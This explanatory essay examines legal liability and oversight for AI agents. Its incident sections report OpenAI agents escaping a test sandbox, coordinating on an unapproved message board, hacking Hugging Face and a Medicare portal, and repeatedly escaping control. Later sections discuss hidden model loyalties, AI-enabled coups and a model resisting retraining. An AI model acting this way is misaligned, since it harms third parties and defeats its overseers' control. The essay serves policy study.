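California compromises by keeping joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but making each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If €700,000 of the harm were economic and €300,000 were not, the victim would recover €820,000.

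Compulsory insurance would make insolvency matter less. The panel Keith describes discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that sets up insurance for nuclear accidents. Panellists warned that insurers would struggle to price the risk, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. One flaw could cause claims against many companies at once, which is what insurers most want to avoid.

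### Why a shared loss can weaken care

Joint liability gets the victim paid, but it does not ensure that everyone takes care. Suppose a precaution costs €400 and prevents €900 of harm, saving €500 overall. If three companies split every loss equally, the company that could take the precaution would spend €400 to save only €300, its third of the loss, so it would be €100 better off doing nothing.

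The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of splitting the loss solves this problem if nobody can see who took care. Suppose each of the three companies can spend €400 on its own precaution, and €900 of harm occurs if any one of them doesn't. A court can see the harm but cannot tell who caused it.

1. If all three take their precautions, there is no harm to pay for.
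2. A company that skips its precaution saves €400, so it needs to expect a bill of at least €400 if harm occurs.
3. The court does not know which company to charge, so all three must expect a bill that large.
4. The three bills come to at least €1,200, but there is only €900 of harm to divide.

At least one company therefore has a reason to skip its precaution even when the others take theirs. Holmström's proof covers the more general case in which each party chooses how much effort to put in.

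One option is for the companies to pay more in total than the harm. Each of the three could owe €900, with €900 of the total going to the victim and €1,800 to a public fund. All three would then take care. But if one failed anyway, the two careful companies would each pay €900 for a mistake they could not have prevented, and whoever controlled the fund would gain from accidents.

The alternative is to find out which company skipped the precaution and charge it the whole €900. The payments then match the harm, and every company has a reason to spend the €400. A negligence rule works this way when the evidence is good, even if it is imperfect. A company will take care if it expects the court to identify it at least four times in nine, since 4/9 of €900 is €400. The best software in the first Who&When tests named the right agent just over half the time, which would be good enough in this example.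 But if the software always named an agent, an innocent company would pay nearly half the time.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a lawsuit that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46 (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The section does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground.

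The section bars a company from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it is narrower than it sounds because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company could use the same facts to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will have to decide when this permitted argument merely restates the forbidden one.

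A defendant can also still blame a partner. Meta blamed its testing partner, the security company Irregular, for one of the 2026 incidents. AB 316 allows this kind of argument because the argument concerns another company's fault. But a tester's mistake would not clear a developer that had chosen the tester carelessly or failed to check the test environment. If both were at fault, a Californian victim could claim all her economic losses from either company.

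Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, objects that AB 316 assumes a single agent. If three companies' agents combine to cause harm, she argues, the law does not specify which company loses the autonomy defence. The law seems to deny the defence to all three, since it covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI at issue. Her objection is stronger about dividing the loss. Product rules about component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but the claimant's records agent chose a translation agent mid-job. Employer-style rules assume that somebody authorised the work. A court could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but without a record of each handover it would have little basis for setting their shares.

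Srinivasan proposes that the law require such records and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. She also wants a default rule for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the agent that assigned the work is primarily responsible. The claimant could then sue her assistant's developer without first finding out which agent misread the date. This presumption resembles the liability firebreak that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but would not require any company's agreement.

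### European rules before and after the harm

The EU AI Act mostly sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It classifies systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits as high-risk, so the drafting agent would almost certainly qualify. Its vendor (the "provider") must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The benefits office (the "deployer") must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months.

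Article 25 extends these duties along the supply chain. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, though many free, open-source tools are exempt. A deployer can also become a provider. For example, the office would take on the provider's duties if it used a general chatbot to decide benefits claims.

Written agreements suit a vendor that picks its suppliers in advance, but they work much less well when agents hire other companies' agents within seconds. Srinivasan points out that the deployer may not even know which agents took part.

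The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the office. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Compensation comes under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It would help an injured person in several ways:

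- She need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later through updates or learning under its control.
- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
- Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and they cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to her.

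But the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the claimant could not use it to recover her €2,400. A company like Hugging Face could not use it either, because only natural persons can claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so the claimant would have to rely on national law.

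Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan calls the first government framework specifically for agentic systems, appeared in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do, assign responsibility among their own staff and suppliers, and test and monitor the agents. The framework gives victims no new legal claim, but it could still matter in a lawsuit, because a company that ignored widely known official advice would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

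### Who pays under the contract?

Some AI companies are writing contracts that make their customers pay for harm, while legislators debate how much the companies should pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Another common clause caps what the provider owes the customer at the previous twelve months' fees.

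Suppose the benefits office pays its vendor €60,000 a year, and a faulty update stops payments to 200 claimants, who lose €2,400 each, or €480,000 in total. If the office compensates the claimants and then recovers as much as the cap allows, the vendor pays €60,000 and the office pays the remaining €420,000. Under the "solely responsible" clause, the office might recover nothing. A small office can rarely get a vendor to drop such terms, but it can compare vendors and buy insurance.

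These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them. The claimants signed nothing with the vendor, so the contract does not remove any claim the law gives them against the vendor. But another clause may require the office to reimburse the vendor, which would return the loss to the office. AB 316 would not prevent this, because a clause about who pays is not an argument that the AI acted autonomously.

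The clause is easier to defend when the customer has control. For example, an office that gives an agent access to every file and ignores the vendor's warnings should bear most of the loss. The clause is hard to justify when the fault is inside the model, because only the developer can find and fix it.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can be hard to apply to hacking by AI agents. Dickinson Wright explains that the law covers intentional access without permission. A company that did not know its agent was breaking into a computer did not intend the access, and the agent has no intent in the legal sense.

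According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close this gap. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk gives its main terms:

- An operator that knowingly runs an AI agent would come under the hacking law if the agent recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
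- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The operator's duty is oddly worded, because recklessness is a state of mind. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's own outline, which makes more sense because it would punish users who *deploy* agents recklessly. Some experts in Keith's report warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law. The bill avoids that assumption by requiring proof that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, but developers who could face prison need to know in advance which safeguards are adequate, and the industry has no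 settled standard.

Hawley argues that companies will train their models more carefully if they know they will be liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules because he thinks they could slow American development. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, prosecutors could not use the new offences against anyone for the summer's attacks, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

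### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it first, on 16 July. OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents had worked together. According to a summary of its findings by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them carried out the attack. By one account in Keith's report, the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI was evaluating their performance.

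If those 1,200 agents had been people, a court would have had to separate the 700 attackers from the 500 or so who only used the board. Here the distinction makes little difference to the victim, because one company, OpenAI, owned, built and ran all the agents and designed the test. It would matter a great deal if the agents had belonged to hundreds of owners. It is still an open question which people at OpenAI decided to run the test without better safeguards, and it can't be answered from METR's count of agents.

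Hugging Face, which the chip company Nvidia had agreed to buy, had the clearest claim for compensation but indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Instead, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

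Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on AB 316 to block any argument that the agents acted by themselves. But AB 316's section 1714.46 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. LASST is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The case may therefore fail before a court considers whether OpenAI was responsible for its agents.

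California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under the same law without the state having lost anything. He opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

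Much of the dispute is about foreseeability. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and could behave unpredictably. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description may be accurate and still not excuse OpenAI, because a company can foresee that a kind of accident is likely without directing or predicting the particular one.

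OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In negligence law, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. California's suit does not depend on negligence, but the state could make the same argument.

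California wants changes in OpenAI's practices, any profits from the conduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000. OpenAI has said it spends more than twice that in a day reviewing its records for incidents. But courts can count violations differently. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and the penalty came to $302 million. If a court found OpenAI's public promises misleading and counted them the same way, the penalties for them could exceed those for the attacks.

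Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the state's attorney general seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Dickinson Wright reports that the state now also wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. As of late November 2026, none of these cases appears to have produced a settlement or a ruling on OpenAI's responsibility for its agents.

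### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Australia had to deal with a breach that nobody there had noticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, though the agent did read some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed. The dates are Australian, so the breach falls on 19 June rather than 18 June, the date given in other accounts.

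| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
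| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and texts | 157 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay before September. After its security team had documented the breach, the company took another four weeks to tell the agency, and it did so by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. At the October hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and accepted that OpenAI should have given partial information sooner, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered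 the breach without the email.

The documents also raise questions about the government's conduct. Services Australia took two more days to brief the minister's advisers after confirming the weakness, and its first written briefing called the incident "low impact". Its head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A government may need time to secure a system before news of a weakness spreads, but the public then depends on two parties with reasons to keep quiet. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman demanded them.

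The inquiry meets most of Bovens's definition of a forum. It obtained an explanation, questioned it and judged it harshly, with the committee's chair calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". But the inquiry could not fine OpenAI, and Altman declined to attend. The consequences come from the government instead, and most are still in the future. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation, and considered whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 but had announced no penalty by late November.

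### Does it pay to stay silent?

OpenAI's disclosures have helped its critics. California's complaint uses the company's admission about losing control more than 80 times, and the Australian inquiry began its questions with a breach that OpenAI had reported itself. Companies that expect their disclosures to be used against them may report less.

Suppose a breach carries a penalty of $1 million, and an outsider has a 10 percent chance of discovering it. A company that reports the breach pays $1 million. If it stays silent, it expects to pay only $100,000. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to add more than $9 million for concealment, which would raise the total penalty above $10 million and the expected penalty above $1 million. Alternatively, the law could reduce the penalty for breaches that companies report promptly. If they paid $200,000, an extra penalty of just over $1 million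 for concealment would be enough. The discount should apply only to the public penalty, not to victims' compensation, because victims have lost just as much either way.

Better detection would also help. If outsiders had a 50 percent chance of discovering a breach, an extra penalty of just over $1 million would make reporting worthwhile even without a discount. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new sign-ups, and independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that companies and the government should publish more about such incidents. He also said that agents do too much work, too fast, for people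 to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Outsiders often cannot see an incident until somebody with access to the company's records looks for it.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and Kwon said it would welcome compulsory reporting in Australia. Such a law would need a deadline counted from when the company first suspects a breach, because waiting until it understands everything can take months. The law would also need to name an office that must receive the report and act on it, since OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread for almost 36 hours.

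## Who can check the companies that control the models?

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least four weeks before Australia did, because OpenAI held the records. AI developers have other powers like this, which can defeat a careful division of roles among agents.

Suppose the drafting agent, the checking agent and the appeals panel's research assistant come from three vendors but run on one developer's model. If the developer retrains the model and it starts to treat late letters as a sign of fraud, all three agents may change in the same week. The agents would still formally check one another, but one company would have changed every step, perhaps by accident. A developer that made such a change deliberately could favour some claimants or hide a fault from investigators. Finding out whether anyone shares control with the developer requires tracing six powers.

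| Power | What the developer could do to the benefits office | Evidence that someone else shares the power |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Change what all three agents treat as suspicious | Outsiders can examine the training and test the result |
| Deployment | Replace the model overnight | Somebody outside management can stop a release |
| Access | Cut off the appeals panel, or keep the best model for itself | Another supplier can take over |
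| Records | Withhold or alter the logs | A second party holds signed copies |
| Appointment of overseers | Pick auditors and directors who won't object | People with no stake in the company pick them |
| Amendment of the rules | Rewrite the agents' instructions or the overseers' powers | Changes need outside consent, or at least public notice |

Sharing one of these powers with an outsider is a weak check if the company can take it back, for example by ending the contract of an auditor who reads its logs. The last two powers therefore matter most, because they determine how long the other checks stay in place. The office can solve part of the problem by keeping its own logs and choosing a checking agent that runs on a different model. But it can't inspect the training, and it has no say in who oversees the developer.

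### When seizing power no longer takes many people

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

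Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even dictators have depended on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make their cooperation unnecessary:

- A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
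- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopts.
- A few senior people could keep superhuman skills in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking for themselves.

According to *AI-enabled coups*, leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are best placed to attempt such a coup. A hidden loyalty in a model would be especially hard to deal with, because the same model could be drafting decisions, checking them and helping to audit itself.

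The argument is a forecast about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for seizing power. A would-be ruler would also need machines to do soldiers' physical work, and the people who run power stations and data centres could still refuse to help. But even partial automation weakens the protection that such refusals provide. If a minister orders the benefits office to stop payments to his critics, twenty caseworkers can refuse. If agents do the work and one caseworker approves it, he needs to persuade or replace only her.

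Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A second supplier may help more against secret loyalties than against ordinary mistakes, because different models often make the same mistakes, but a rival company has no reason to make its model loyal to another company's chief executive.

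### Can a model refuse its own developer?

Anthropic's answer is that its Claude models should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from these models. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw discusses a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break competition law.

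One objection is that Anthropic writes this rule, trains the model to follow it and can change it. The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, so Claude may decline a task but should not deceive its overseers or resist retraining. If Anthropic's leaders wanted help that Claude refused to give, they could train a more obedient version. They might not need to, because the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

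Letting Claude resist retraining would be worse, since nobody could correct it if it mistook a lawful order for a power grab. Claude's refusal still has some value, because retraining takes time and involves staff who might object or tell someone. It also protects against customers and junior employees, who cannot retrain the model.

Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not settle how amendments work or who controls them. He accepts that it is too early to make amendments difficult, because Anthropic will have to correct mistakes as it learns more. If Anthropic published every change, with reasons, before it took effect, the company could still correct the document and outsiders could object. Outsiders would still have to test the model to find out whether it had learned the published rules.

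### Anthropic's trust

A different check applies to the people who run Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can use a special class of shares to select and remove some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan gave directors chosen by the trustees a majority, with four of seven seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of the others.

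Anthropic explains that the Trust's existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. This keeps investors from picking trustees, but it gives the company some influence over who oversees it. Stockholders also have the final say over the Trust's powers, because a large enough supermajority can change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justifies this as a safeguard for an experimental structure, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power.

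Anthropic's trustees advise the board and management but cannot block a model's release. To stop one, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the model could be on sale before they finished. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the trustees have appointed directors but never removed one. Outsiders can't tell whether they have had no reason to or are reluctant to.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

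A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, under a structure the company adopted in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model.

The foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests. When the structure took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat only on the foundation's board and observed the company's board meetings. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has prevented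 a disaster or never objected to anything. They could judge its work better if it published a short notice each time it delayed a release, even without the technical details.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days with a mostly new board. The directors had the authority to fire him but needed the staff's cooperation to make the decision last. The case shows that leaders' dependence on their staff, which Davidson and colleagues worry could disappear, does not always protect accountability.

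### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team verify that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

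CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, which must make sure problems get fixed. But if the committee ignores a warning, nobody outside the company has a right to hear about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)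 describes the arrangement as companies policing themselves.

The Accord could still lead to stronger requirements. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit will also find it harder to argue later that audits are impractical.

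### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the Accord, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have implemented this quite differently.

Anthropic began in October by giving employee-level access to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can tell readers what kind of material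 Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Evaluators in a lower tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its inspectors home, whereas METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it reviews, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

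METR's published work suggests that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic does. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides what to do if it is crossed, so METR's disagreement has no automatic consequence.

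Redactions can also make a critical report hard to check. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR reported that Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the study was separate from the embedded programme, so the narrower redaction rules agreed in October have not yet been tested on a study like this one.

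OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

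Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, said that none of the four organisations can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

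Apollo is also limited in how it may use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would know only that something was missing, not what it was.

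Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual complaints largely match the assessors' accounts. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worth having and plausibly enough to meet the Accord, though it falls short of what Altman promised.

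Employees' willingness to talk also matters, whatever the agreements allow. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. It does not list private evaluators as recipients of such reports.

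### Audit laws and the four tests

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require an outside audit. Legislators have considered outside checks in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405.

The two California bills took different approaches in their 2025 versions. SB 813 would have let the state designate private expert bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to submit to scrutiny, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. This would have made auditors answerable to an agency that their clients did not control.

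| Check | Independence | Access | Publication | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor under the Accord | The company chooses its auditor | The company and the auditor settle it | No duty to publish | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Takes no payment, but Anthropic can end its access | Broadly like that of Anthropic's risk teams | No approval needed, limited redactions | Publicity only |
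| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI agrees the scope | Selected models and records, approved employees | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using conversations | Publicity only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Some findings | None |
| SB 53 | The state enforces it | Incident reports, but no right to inspect models | Developers publish their safety plans | Up to $1 million per violation |

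The private evaluators have better access than the state, but only the state can impose a penalty. A law could require companies to admit qualified evaluators and could let a regulator act on what they find. Publicity puts some pressure on companies, since customers and investors read the evaluators' reports, but a company can usually tolerate a week of bad press more easily than an order to stop.

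### Who pays the auditor?

An honest auditor can still hesitate to upset a client. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded evaluation, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement, including holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the team that works with Anthropic may care a great deal about keeping it.

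METR accepts no payment for evaluating models, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it access and use their models for free. It still depends on the companies, because it can't do this work if a company stops cooperating. Evaluators also increasingly need AI to read the records. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

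An experiment on pollution audits suggests that auditors can be more accurate when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true figure. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some plants to get a randomly assigned auditor instead, with a fixed fee from a central fund and spot checks on the auditor's readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the payment alone.

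AI developers could similarly pay into a fund, and a public body could assign evaluators from a list. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because smokestack readings follow a standard method, while few people can judge an unreleased model. If only three organisations are qualified, random assignment would make little difference, and all three may employ friends of the people they assess. The public body could also come under the industry's influence, especially if its staff hope to work for a developer later. Fixed terms, published reasons for decisions and a waiting period before staff can join a developer would reduce that risk but make it harder to recruit experts.

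### Would one strong hand be safer?

Some of the arguments for concentrating control are about safety too. Each additional organisation that holds a copy of a dangerous model gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each has a 2 percent chance of losing its copy each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 2 percent with one holder and about 18 percent with ten. Vetoes also cause delay. If five bodies must all approve an urgent security fix, and each wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time, they will block the fix 41 percent of the time. A single controller could act at once, and everybody would know whom to blame, as Hamilton argued.

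The risk of theft is a good reason to keep few copies of a model, but not to let one person control it. METR's staff work on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's equipment, so they can examine a model without owning a copy. The risk of delay is a reason to choose carefully which decisions need many approvals. An organisation can require several approvals to release a model, or to restart one after an accident, while letting a single officer stop it. A *k*-of-*n* rule can set the number of approvals required anywhere between one and all *n*.

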